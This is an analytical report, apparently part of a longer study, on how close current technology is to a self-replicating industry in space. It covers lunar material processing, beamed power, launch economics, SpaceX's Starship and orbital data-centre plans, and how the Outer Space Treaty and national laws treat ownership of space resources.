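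The samples support O'Neill's expectation that carbonaceous asteroids contain materials the Moon lacks. Bennu's material is nearly 5 per cent carbon, about 450 times the proportion NASA gives for lunar soil, and it also contains nitrogen and water-bearing minerals. The mission also showed that mining there could be awkward, because the surface gave so little resistance that the sampling arm sank about half a metre into it.

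Private companies have achieved much less. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries planned to mine asteroids, but both had been sold by 2019 without reaching one. AstroForge launched a small refining experiment into Earth orbit in 2023 but could never switch it on. In February 2025 it launched Odin, a probe meant to fly past an asteroid, and soon lost contact with it. These were cheap early attempts, so we can infer little from them about what a determined Leader could do. But no company yet has an asteroid mining operation that could give it the head start in Stone's story.

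### From soil to solar cells

The rocket company Blue Origin (2023) reported making solar cells and aluminium wire from simulant, and purifying the silicon to more than 99.999 per cent. The Luxembourg company Maana Electric (2024) announced silicon cells made by a different process, which uses molten salt to extract the silicon. Both claims come from the companies themselves.

Computer chips require much purer silicon than solar cells do. Silicon for electronics is usually at least 99.9999999 per cent pure, with 10,000 times fewer impurities than Blue Origin reported.

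According to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*, the Blue Alchemist system has passed its critical design review, the check before engineers build the final version. The company planned to run it autonomously in a simulated lunar environment in 2026. That would be more informative than testing another isolated cell, because the same equipment would have to carry material through several steps.

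Researchers at the University of Potsdam make solar cells without purifying silicon. They melt simulated moon dust into glass and coat it with perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well even in very thin layers. Optics & Photonics News' *Perovskites and Moon Dust Could Power Lunar Settlements* reports a 99 per cent reduction in transported weight and an efficiency of 23 per cent. The 23 per cent figure seems to be a projection for clearer glass, and the cells tested reached about 10 per cent.

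At 10 per cent efficiency, Metzger's first set of machines would need about 470 square metres of cells to get its 64 kilowatts, and NASA's 100-tonne factory would need about 12,500 square metres for its 1.7 megawatts. Laboratory cells are usually around a square centimetre. The Brighter Side of News' *Solar cells made from moon dust could power future space missions* reports an estimate that about 3 tonnes of equipment could make the panels on the Moon, and that this would be better than bringing panels from Earth once the system passed 3 megawatts. Solar panels look like the easiest large component for a seed to make locally, but its growth would still depend on launches from Earth for the remaining 1 per cent of their weight.

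### Sending power without wires

Beamed power could keep a lunar factory running through the night or supply machines in shaded craters, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury depends on it.

The clearest test of wireless power transfer in orbit so far is MAPLE, which the California Institute of Technology launched in January 2023. *Wireless Power Transfer in Space using Flexible, Lightweight, Coherent Arrays* (Ayling, Fikes and colleagues, 2024) reports that MAPLE's 32 small antennas sent microwaves to receivers in the same box, which delivered at most 251 milliwatts, enough to light an LED. The current and voltage given in the paper imply that the amplifiers used about 6.4 watts, so roughly 4 per cent of that arrived as usable power. Output fell by about 15 per cent over the mission because six of the 32 amplifiers weakened.

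MAPLE also aimed its beam at a rooftop in Pasadena, where a dish detected it. Ayling and colleagues describe this only as detection, because the receiver used more power than it collected. They had predicted a signal of around 10⁻¹⁷ watts.

Tests on the ground have reached much higher power. Xinhua (2026) reports that a team at Xidian University in China delivered 1,180 watts over 100 metres, with an electricity-to-electricity efficiency of 20.8 per cent. Reim, in *Star Catcher Demos Laser Power Beaming 1.1 kW*, reports that the American company Star Catcher sent 1.1 kilowatts by laser over more than a kilometre. The previous record, according to *Star Catcher Industries Reports Wireless Power Beaming Record* (2025), was 800 watts, set by the US defence research agency DARPA in May 2025. Enlit World reports that Star Catcher also recharged a lunar rover's batteries, a task closer to what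 a factory in the dark would need.

Running a seed entirely on beamed power would require sending 60 to 1,500 times as much power as Star Catcher did, over hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Efficiency may be less of a problem. If solar cells converted 30 per cent of sunlight and the link matched Xidian's, about 6 per cent of the energy would reach Mercury, compared with the third that Armstrong and Sandberg assume. A collector would then take two weeks instead of three days to lift the material for another collector. With the five-year processing time, dismantling Mercury would take about 51 years instead of 36.

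*This Satellite Could Be the First Step Toward a Power Grid* (Rabie, 2026) reports that Star Catcher planned to launch a satellite in October 2026 and send power by laser to another spacecraft, which nobody had done before. *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo* (Reim, 2025) describes Aetherflux's plan to send about a kilowatt of power to Earth from low orbit.

Such plans often fall behind schedule. *Japanese satellite will beam solar power to Earth in 2025* described a mission called OHISAMA that would transmit for a few minutes and then recharge for several days. Tanaka, Fujino and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress Status of OHISAMA Project* that the 180-kilogram satellite is still being assembled. One goal of the mission is to light an LED on the ground using only power from orbit.

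### Making parts in orbit

The International Space Station has had a plastic 3D printer since 2014, and the European Space Agency (ESA) added a metal one in 2024. ESA's printer weighs about 180 kilograms and makes steel parts of up to 250 grams. Noise rules limit it to four hours a day, so each part takes two to four weeks. That is at most 2 to 4.5 grams per working hour, while Metzger and colleagues assume 500 grams. Even running day and night, the printer would need roughly five to nine years to print its own weight.

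ESA built its metal 3D printer to test printing safely in weightlessness, so a printer built for a factory could be much faster. But the steel wire comes from Earth, and the printer can't make its own laser, motors or electronics.

Commercial work in orbit mostly aims at small products that sell for high prices on Earth, such as drug crystals and optical fibre. Jewett (2026) reports in *SpaceX Launches New Microgravity Lab Demo, Starfall* that SpaceX flew a new re-entry vehicle for this work in June 2026. Regular flights would give companies more practice at running equipment in orbit, but they would have little reason to make heavy machinery there, and their raw materials would still come from Earth.

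### Machines that build machines

In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four identical cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. People supplied the cubes, each with its motor and electronics inside. As with NASA's fuse-inserting robot, nearly all the manufacturing had happened beforehand.

Cornell's robot assembled parts but didn't make them, while RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath, makes some of its own parts. By 2008 it could print about half of them from plain plastic, not counting nuts and bolts. People still had to buy the motors and circuits and put the machine together.

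NASA has also tested robots that build structures. In work published in 2024, three small robots from its Ames Research Center assembled a frame from 256 lattice blocks in just over 100 hours. A seed could use similar robots to put up canopies and sheds, which make up much of its mass but are the easiest things to build.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a closed production loop, in which machines turn raw soil and sunlight into working copies of themselves without people. This hasn't been done even on Earth, where air, gravity and repair crews make production easier. The closest industrial example may be a factory of the Japanese company Fanuc, where robots have built other robots since 2001, for up to 30 days at a time without workers. Suppliers still provide metal, chips and many other components, and people handle the problems that remain after those 30 days.

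Better AI could close much of this gap. In Sierra Space's vacuum test, the scales that weighed the simulant began giving unexpectedly noisy readings, the kind of fault an unattended factory would need to handle. The engineers suspected electrical interference before they found that the pumps were shaking the chamber. An AI with good sensors could plausibly diagnose this fault. If AI-directed robots learned to run and repair whole factories on Earth, most of the doubt about labour and control in space would disappear.

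They would leave more doubt about the physical processes. A robot that can maintain a steel mill may still fail when lunar dust gets into its joints, and its skill wouldn't show how long an electrode lasts in molten soil. Sierra Space has tested a dust-resistant valve through more than 10,000 cycles, equal to about 14 months of use at one cycle an hour. A factory needs similar results for every moving part. AI could run many such tests at once, but a test of whether a machine survives a year can still take that long.

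The most useful test would run a complete set of machines in a large vacuum chamber for a year, with simulant and power but no people or spare parts. A test of Metzger's first set would show whether real output is closer to the published figure or to Turyshev's weakest case. If industry doubled as fast as the set made its own mass, a one-year lead would give the leader about 90 per cent of the total at the published rate, but 55 per cent in Turyshev's weakest case. The chamber couldn't reproduce lunar gravity or every property of real soil, but before anyone launched a seed, the test would measure output, wear and the share of parts the machines couldn't make.

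## Launch and orbital computing as they stand in 2026

Whoever builds a working seed still has to get it off Earth, and SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company run by Elon Musk, now does most of the world's launches. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. It wants to put data centres in orbit and plans to build factories on the Moon.

### Who puts mass into orbit

SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it had launched more than 80 per cent of all mass to orbit each year since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). The table lists its launch counts and rough estimates of the mass those rockets carried. A Falcon 9 full of Starlink internet satellites carries 16 or 17 tonnes, but many other missions carry much less.

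| Year | SpaceX's Falcon launches | SpaceX's mass to orbit (estimate) | Everyone else, if SpaceX had 80% | Chinese launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96 | 1,200 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 67 |
| 2024 | 134 | 1,600 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 68 |
| 2025 | 165 | 2,200 tonnes | 550 tonnes | about 90 |

Fortune gives a total of 7,400 tonnes with the 80 per cent claim. That is hard to reconcile with the launch record, because every Falcon since the start of 2023 would have had to carry about 17 tonnes, close to the most a Falcon 9 can lift when SpaceX recovers the booster. The figure is more likely SpaceX's total for its whole history.

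China is a distant second in tonnage, though it launches more often than its tonnage suggests because its rockets are smaller. Russia made 17 launches in 2025 and Europe fewer than ten. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* reports that Starlink owns 9,700 of the roughly 15,000 working satellites. Most of what SpaceX launches is therefore its own equipment, so its share reflects how much it chose to build as well as how much others could have lifted.

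Falcon launches grew by 72 per cent in two years, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. That is fast for heavy industry but much slower than the yearly doubling that Binder calculates for an automated economy.

### What a kilogram costs

SpaceX charges about $67 million for a Falcon 9 launch, according to the investor Tunguz. The glossary of SpaceX's filing to sell shares to the public, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the rocket's capacity as about 23 tonnes. That works out to $2,900 per kilogram, or $3,900 with the 17 tonnes a Falcon 9 can carry while saving its booster. Both figures are far below the average of $18,500 per kilogram that a 2018 NASA paper gave for launches between 1970 and 2000.

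Launch prices haven't fallen much lately, though. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $62 million in 2016, before it had reflown any booster, and it has since reused one booster 34 times. SpaceX kept the savings from reuse. In 2020 one of its executives put its own cost at about $28 million a launch, or $1,650 per kilogram for a 17-tonne load. On those figures, SpaceX gets 2.4 times as much launch per dollar as a customer does. If both spent the same amount on seeds, SpaceX's would be larger by that factor, which is a lead of 1.3 doublings by the head-start formula.

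### Starship, achieved and promised

Nearly every plan for industry in space now assumes Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, whose two stages are both meant to return to the launch site and fly again. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that all 13 earlier flights were suborbital and that SpaceX cut this one short after nearly two orbits. One engine failed on each stage during the climb. *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026) describes how the upper stage burned its other five engines for longer and still released 26 new Starlink satellites, the programme's first meaningful payload.

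The 15th flight, in mid-November, went better. The ship released another 26 satellites, stayed up for most of a day, and came back to Texas, where the launch tower's arms caught it. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) calls this the first catch of a ship. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it diverted to the Gulf of Mexico and exploded when it hit the water, according to Barker's *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes* (2026).

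| | Achieved by late November 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Flights to orbit | 2 | thousands a year |
| Payload | 26 Starlink satellites, under half a full load | 100 tonnes |
| Recovery | ship once, boosters on some earlier tests, never both from one flight | both stages every time |
| Cost per kilogram | not known | about $185 |

The last target comes from *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026), which reports that SpaceX spent $3 billion on Starship in 2025 and wants to cut the historical $18,500 per kilogram by 99 per cent, to $185. At 100 tonnes a flight, that leaves $18.5 million per flight to cover all costs, including the vehicle. Industry analysts estimated in 2024 that a complete Starship cost around $90 million to build. If propellant and operations took $10 million per flight, the remaining $8.5 million would cover the build cost after about 11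 flights. Falcon boosters have flown many more times than that, but they never reach orbital speed, so the heat of re-entry is much less severe for them than for Starship's upper stage.

### How earlier promises turned out

Spaceflight has a long record of forecasts, and some of them are old enough to check.

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| NASA, 1972: Space Shuttle flights for $10.5 million each, up to 60 a year | about $1.5 billion each over the programme's life, at most 9 a year |
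| Musk, 2017: cargo Starships land on Mars in 2022 | none had left Earth orbit by November 2026 |
| Musk, September 2019: Starship reaches orbit within six months | seven years |
| Musk, February 2022: a Starship flight costs under $10 million within two or three years | SpaceX had yet to recover both stages from one flight in November 2026 |
| SpaceX, May 2026: Starship delivers payloads in the second half of 2026 | 28 September 2026 |

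Adjusted for inflation, a Shuttle flight cost roughly 25 times what NASA had promised, and O'Neill's plans for space colonies depended on the promised price. The Shuttle was so expensive partly because it flew rarely, which spread the wages of a large permanent workforce over only a few flights. Starship's $185 target also depends on frequent flights.

SpaceX's record also includes successes. It landed and reused its boosters when most of the industry doubted that doing so would pay, and its forecast in May for a rocket that was nearly ready came true in four months. Its dates seem credible for hardware already on the pad, but not for new abilities at scale. KSL's *SpaceX's Starship reaches orbit for the first time, deploys Starlink satellites* (2026) reports a plan for routine flights from late 2026, which falls between these two cases. SpaceX has warned investors that delays to Starship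 would hold back its whole growth strategy, as Wang and Brock reported for Reuters.

All of these delays happened with human engineers. A Leader with automated research might move faster, at least on design, but it would still have to fly rockets to find out what breaks.

### Why AI companies want to leave the ground

Orbital data centres are the first large business that might pay for launches on this scale. They appeal partly because satellites orbiting along the line between day and night get almost constant sunlight, so they need few batteries. Leicht estimates that a solar panel there produces four times as much energy as the same panel on the ground, while Google has claimed up to eight times as much. Both could be right for different places, since a panel in a desert gets several times as much sun over a year as one under northern cloud.

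Speed may matter more than cheap power. On the ground, a developer has to find a site, connect to the grid and put up buildings, and any of these steps can go wrong. Satellites come off a production line and launch on a schedule. Leicht argues that an industry now spending trillions would pay extra for that predictability.

Local politics is another reason to put data centres in orbit. Opposition to data centres on the ground has spread across the United States, and communities with good sites have begun to ask for more in return. A company in orbit would have far fewer governments to deal with, because counties can't block satellites. Leicht, who is uneasy about this, expects control to pass to the agencies that license launches and radio links, and to the few places with launch sites.

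### What is in orbit and what is planned

Little AI computing hardware is in orbit so far. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. A gigawatt data centre holds several hundred thousand chips of that class. Leicht reports that Starcloud has since raised $250 million and plans 88,000 satellites with a combined power of 20 gigawatts, or about 230 kilowatts each.

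Google's Project Suncatcher, announced the same month, would fly 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across. Google tested its AI chips in a proton beam to simulate radiation in orbit. The memory was the weakest part, but it began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose Google expects over five years. The company planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

China started earlier. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which should eventually have 2,800. According to Chinese reports, the 12 can together perform five quadrillion operations a second. If those are the simple 8-bit operations common in AI, two or three H100s could match all 12 satellites. The satellites mainly process images and other data collected in space, so less of it has to be sent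 to Earth. In January 2026 China's main state space contractor announced a five-year plan that includes gigawatt-scale computing in orbit.

SpaceX has the most detailed design. *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026) describes AI1, a satellite that would supply 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, enough for roughly one rack of Nvidia's current chips. At the stated 70 kilowatts per tonne, it would weigh about two tonnes. The chips are interchangeable, partly because SpaceX has had trouble securing enough of them.

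SpaceX has moved its stated schedule earlier since June, when it told investors it would start deploying these satellites "as early as 2028". By August, Musk was promising the first ones for the last quarter of 2027 and significant scale in 2028, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Маск прогнозує запуск орбітального дата-центру SpaceX на кінець 2027 року* (2026). In September, the company's finance chief also gave 2027, according to Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026). A first satellite in 2027 seems possible, since Falcon 9 could launch it if Starship isn't ready. SpaceX has usually missed targets like reaching significant scale in 2028.

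On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million of them under the name Starmind. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX must launch all of them by 2040. At 50 per rocket, that would take 20,000 Starship flights, or about 1,400 a year. But the licence does little to commit SpaceX to launching them. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and has posted no bond, according to Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*. The FCC also accepted the debris plan only for orbits below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX wants to put nearly all of the satellites higher. Canales, who used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the licence, expects a pilot fleet at most.

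### Heat, repair and networking

A data centre on the ground releases its heat into the air or uses it to evaporate water. A satellite can only radiate its heat, under the same law that limits how fast machines could dismantle Mercury, and a good radiator emits about 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum. AI1 has 110 square metres of radiator. If both faces of the panels radiate, they need to run at about 48 °C to shed 120 kilowatts and 67 °C to shed 150. If the 110 square metres already counts both faces, the figures are 109 °C and 131 °C, which is too hot for chips cooled by the liquid that runs through the radiator. Sunlight and heat from Earth would raise all four temperatures a little.

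So cooling is possible, but the margin is thin. Griessel reports that Musk dismisses the debate as "bizarre" and points to SpaceX's 10,000 satellites. Those satellites do shed heat, but each handles far less than AI1 would. A gigawatt of AI1s would need nearly a square kilometre of radiator filled with pumped liquid, and even a small piece of debris could puncture it and cause a leak.

Leicht worries more about repair, which he calls near-impossible. Meta recorded 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on a cluster of 16,384 chips in 2024. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. If every fault were permanent, a cluster that nobody could repair would lose a fifth of the total computing it could have done over five years. Many faults clear after a restart, so the true loss would be smaller.

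Hardware failure still matters, because chips cost far more than power. Nvidia values its equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre at around $35 billion. Electricity for the same centre, at four cents a kilowatt-hour, costs $1.75 billion over five years. If a quarter of Meta's faults were permanent, the lost computing would be worth about $1.9 billion, more than free sunlight would save. Companies plan to launch spare capacity instead of making repairs, which adds to their launch costs.

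Networking limits what the satellites could do. Training a large model means splitting it among thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Google reached 1.6 terabits a second with a laser link in its laboratory, but the 72 chips inside one of Nvidia's racks share around 1,000 terabits a second. To get faster links, Google proposes flying the satellites only a hundred metres or two apart, which no one has tried with so many satellites. Answering users' questions is easier, because a single rack can run most models by itself. Leicht expects that work to move to orbit first, and training there to be "fringe but doable" in the 2030s.

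### When orbit would be cheaper

Google's Suncatcher paper puts the break-even launch price at about $200 per kilogram. A Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kilograms for each kilowatt of solar power and lasts around five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs about $800 per kilowatt per year, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for electricity. Google thought launch prices could reach $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if Starship flew about 180 times a year.

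SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne would make the satellite lighter, at 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt. The same calculation then gives these costs.

| Launch cost per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| $2,900 (Falcon 9's price) | $8,300 |
| $1,650 (SpaceX's own cost, on the 2020 figure) | $4,700 |
| $200 (Google's break-even) | $570 |
| $185 (Starship's target) | $530 |
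| $100 | $290 |

Electricity on the ground costs $350 per kilowatt per year at four cents a kilowatt-hour and $700 at eight. Orbital computing isn't close to competitive when launched on Falcon 9. At Starship's target price, launch alone would cost less than electricity at eight cents but more than electricity at four, and the satellite would add to that. But orbital computing needs no land, buildings or grid connection, so the comparison may not matter to a company that can't get a grid connection at any price.

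More complete models find that computing is cheaper on Earth for now. In the four independent models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs at least 1.5 times as much as an equivalent data centre on Earth, and over 3 times as much in the least favourable model. Starcloud's assumed launch cost has also shifted, according to Canales's newsletter, from $30 per kilogram in its early plans to the $500 its chief executive cited in March 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has questioned whether Starmind could supply a meaningful amount of computing, although OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business.

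### A terawatt launched from Earth

Leicht estimates that a gigawatt of orbital computing takes 250 launches, so a terawatt, which is a thousand gigawatts, would take 250,000. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts, so a terawatt of computing would equal 29 per cent of present electricity use. SpaceX's figures for AI1 imply fewer launches. A gigawatt would weigh 14,300 tonnes, or 143 full loads of 100 tonnes, and a terawatt would take 143,000 loads. But the two Starships that have reached orbit carried less than half a load each, so Leicht's estimate is reasonable to use.

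The satellites also wear out. If they last five years, a fleet stops growing once it has five years' worth of launches in orbit, because every new satellite then replaces an old one.

| Starship launches a year | Computing added each year | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.6 gigawatts | 3 gigawatts |
| 1,000 | 4 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts |
| 10,000 | 40 gigawatts | 200 gigawatts |
| 50,000 | 200 gigawatts | 1 terawatt |

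The first row shows the number of launches that Canales counts as approved or cleared at SpaceX's three sites. That many launches would add less capacity in a year than one large data centre on the ground, and SpaceX is aiming for 5 to 10 gigawatts on the ground by 2027. The company's goal for orbit is 100 gigawatts a year, which it concedes "will require thousands of launches per year". That goal would take 25,000 launches a year by Leicht's estimate and 14,300 by AI1's specifications.

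The bottom row corresponds to 137 launches a day. Starting from 145 a year, SpaceX would need 8.4 doublings to reach that rate. This would take about 22 years at Falcon's recent pace of growth, or a little over eight years if launches doubled every year.

Fuel supply wouldn't prevent 50,000 Starship launches. Each launch burns over a thousand tonnes of methane, so together they would use about 2 per cent of the world's annual natural gas production. Within about six months, the satellites would generate as much energy as that methane contained. Launch pads, factories, chips and room in the best orbits are more likely to run short, though AI-directed construction could ease the shortages of launch pads and factories.

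Even so, a terawatt is only a twentieth of the world's total energy supply. Everything in such a fleet would come from Earth, so it could grow no faster than the factories and rockets that supply it. The fleet might give its owner a large share of the world's computing, which would be valuable in an AI-driven economy, but it wouldn't let that economy grow beyond Earth's resource limits.

### SpaceX's plan for the Moon

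SpaceX seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its share registration document defines a "lunar mass driver" as a launch system that the company intends to build on the Moon, using electromagnetic force instead of rockets. This is the electric track that O'Neill wanted in the 1970s. The glossary also includes a Kardashev Type II civilization, which uses the whole energy output of its star, and Terafab, a chip-making project whose long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. City AM quotes the company's belief that a presence on the Moon "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". Sutherland's *From Starlink to SkyMind* lists lunar manufacturing among the future markets in the filing.

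According to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), an award to Musk of about 302 million shares depends on orbital data centres that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The shares would be worth some $154 billion if SpaceX reached a market value of about $6.6 trillion. The computing target is about five times the world's present energy supply, and launching that much from Earth every year would take 25 million Starship flights, or 48 a minute. Nobody could meet the target without industry beyond Earth, so SpaceX has in effect tied Musk's pay to the route that Davidson and Stone describe.

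A mass driver would need relatively little power to launch satellites from the Moon. At 100 tonnes a launch, Leicht's figure implies 25 million tonnes of satellites for each terawatt. Launching that mass from the Moon in a year would take about 2.2 gigawatts if the track wasted no energy, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Making the satellites on the Moon is the hard part. If a fifth of their mass still came from Earth, deploying a terawatt a year would take 50,000 Starship launches a year. Even if only 1 per cent did, it would take 2,500.

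Despite the pay award and the glossary, SpaceX has published no design for a factory. In the same filing, it warns investors that its plans for orbital computing and for industry on the Moon and beyond are at an early stage and may never make money. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts this warning with the company's earlier talk of "a self-growing city on the Moon". Lawyers write such warnings to protect companies from lawsuits, so this one doesn't prove that SpaceX has lost faith in the plans, but it describes the state of the technology more accurately than the slogans do.

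### Who would start ahead

SpaceX would have by far the best position if the race for space began tomorrow, and its nearest American rivals are struggling. Amazon is building a satellite network to compete with Starlink and had booked Vulcan, another American rocket, to launch nearly half of it. Canales's newsletter reports that a failure in November took Vulcan out of service, that the next flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn has slipped to January, and that Amazon has booked Falcon 9s from SpaceX. *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation* (David, 2026) notes that the FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres. Most of those companies would need someone else's rocket.

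Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* argues that SpaceX would hold a monopoly on off-grid computing if Starship brought launch below $100 per kilogram, but that monopoly would not necessarily be permanent. In December 2025 two new Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights, but both failed to land their boosters. SpaceX had first landed a booster about ten years earlier, in December 2015. China also dominates solar panel manufacturing, and Leicht points out that panels could become the scarce component once rockets are plentiful.

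The best rockets and the best AI may also belong to different companies or countries. SpaceX owns an AI company, but if another developer or country automates its economy first, that Leader would have to buy launches from SpaceX, take them by government order, or build its own rockets. If the Leader is SpaceX, or the United States acting through it, Elon Musk would have unusual influence over the result, because he was due to hold about 82 per cent of the votes in SpaceX after it sold shares to the public.

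How useful this launch capacity is depends on the mass of the seed factory. A Starship must refuel in orbit before going to the Moon, and estimates range from about 10 to 20 tanker flights per landing. SpaceX has never transferred propellant between two ships in orbit. If it succeeds, 145 launches a year could land 7 to 13 ships on the Moon, carrying perhaps 700 to 1,300 tonnes of cargo. That would be enough for several of NASA's 100-tonne seed factories, and no rival could deliver nearly as much.

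Metzger's first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes, and China's existing Long March 5 could probably deliver it in about four launches. If so small a set can grow into an industry with few imports, SpaceX's 80 per cent share of the world's launch mass would do little to stop a determined rival. That share would be a much stronger barrier if the industry kept needing thousands of tonnes from Earth.

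## Space law and what states do under it

A Leader that could land a seed on the Moon would also need the right to use the site, or a way to operate without that right. The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. States negotiated it mainly to keep the Cold War from spreading to the Moon, and none of its 17 articles mentions mining.

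### What the treaty allows and forbids

Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use, and gives them free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also requires that this use benefit all countries, but it doesn't entitle any country to a particular share.

Article II bans national appropriation, so a state cannot make a place or body in space its own by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by "any other means". Although a state on Earth could often gain title to empty land by occupying it for long enough, a state could run a mine in the same lunar crater for fifty years and still not own the crater.

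Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise them. A few writers have argued that Article II's ban on claiming territory binds only states, so a company could claim land for itself. But a company's title is worth little unless a government enforces it, and a government that did so would be treating the land as its own, which Article II forbids.

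Under Article VIII, being in space doesn't change who owns an object, even one "landed or constructed on a celestial body", and the state that registered the object keeps jurisdiction over it. A Leader could therefore own every factory on a site without owning the ground underneath.

Under Article IX, states must act with "due regard" for each other's interests. A state that expects its project to interfere harmfully with another's must consult first, and a state that fears interference may ask for consultation, but neither can veto the other's project.

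Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any state withdraw one year after giving notice. No state has done so. During that year, an industry that doubles yearly would double once, and one that doubles monthly would double twelve times.

### Who owns what a miner digs up

Article II clearly covers the Moon, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers iron that a company has mined there. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* calls the legality of space mining "highly controversial among states and experts alike".

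The best case for owning material extracted in space starts from the freedom to use space. Using the Moon must include consuming some of it, because even a rover that heats a soil sample destroys the sample. The law of the sea has long let fishing crews own what they catch on the high seas, though nobody owns the seas themselves. Governments have also behaved as though they own what they bring home. The United States kept 382 kilograms of Apollo samples and gave small pieces to other countries. Three grains of Soviet lunar soil sold at auction in 1993 and again in 2018, and no government seems to have called this appropriation.

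*Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), by the space settlement advocacy group Space Renaissance International, adds an argument from a later treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979. That agreement bans ownership of natural resources "in place", which suggests that people can own them once they have moved them. The group also argues that government budgets can't pay for a lasting human presence in space and that private investors need certainty.

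The opposing case is that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has no exception for things that can be moved. It bans appropriation by use, and mining iron to sell is a use of the Moon. A government that gives its citizens title to lunar iron is also granting something it never owned. On this view, the Apollo samples are a weak precedent because Article I separately protects the freedom of scientific research and the amounts were tiny. The comparison with fishing is also weak because fish stocks can replenish themselves, while ice taken from a lunar crater is not replaced.

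The case for ownership seems stronger for small amounts, because half a century of practice supports it, but it weakens as the amounts grow. A company that takes all the ice from a crater leaves little that anyone else would want, and one that mines a small asteroid completely takes the asteroid itself. A self-replicating industry would reach that scale, and no past practice shows how the law would treat it.

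### National laws and rival coalitions

The Moon Agreement was an attempt to settle the question by treaty. It declares the Moon, its resources and those of other bodies in the solar system the common heritage of mankind. Its members promised that, once mining was about to become feasible, they would set up an international system to govern it and share the benefits equitably. Only 17 states now belong, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, a year after giving notice.

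Several governments have instead passed laws of their own.

| Country | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2015 | entitles citizens to own and sell space resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations |
| Luxembourg | 2017 | declares that people can own space resources, and requires companies to get authorisation |
| United Arab Emirates | 2019 | lets the government license companies to extract and trade space resources |
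| Japan | 2021 | gives licensed companies ownership of what they extract under an approved plan |

The American law leaves part of the dispute unresolved because it is unclear when a company comes to own a space resource. The law defines a space resource as something "in situ", meaning still in its natural place, but grants ownership only of a resource "obtained". Durrani sets out the conflicting interpretations in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*. If finding a deposit counts as obtaining it, the law comes close to granting mining claims, but it is much easier to reconcile with Article II if the company has to dig the material up first. Congress added that it was not asserting sovereignty over any celestial body, which favours this second, narrower reading.

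According to the Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025), these laws also carry out each state's duty under Article VI to authorise and supervise its companies. That duty is a fair reason to license companies, but it doesn't imply that they may own the resources they find.

When EJIL: Talk!'s *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law* discussed the American and Luxembourg laws, it estimated that robotic mining was still at least 20 to 25 years away. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, Israel argues that the 2015 Act matters less for its content than as a sign of change in who makes space law and how. The UN has produced no new space treaty since 1979, while individual governments can legislate in months. Mak (2025), in *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements*, places Italy's space law of June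 2025 in the same trend.

In 2020, NASA tried to back the laws with practice by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, for between $1 and $15,000 each. NASA would take ownership of the soil while it was still on the Moon. One seller was the Japanese company ispace, whose latest lander, Resilience, failed in 2025, according to Space4Peace's *Moon mining is getting closer to reality*.

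Also in 2020, the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. About 60 countries had signed by the start of 2026. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The accords also provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where others' activities could harmfully interfere with it. A state that sets one up should announce it, base its size on engineering needs, respect free access, and end it when the operation ends.

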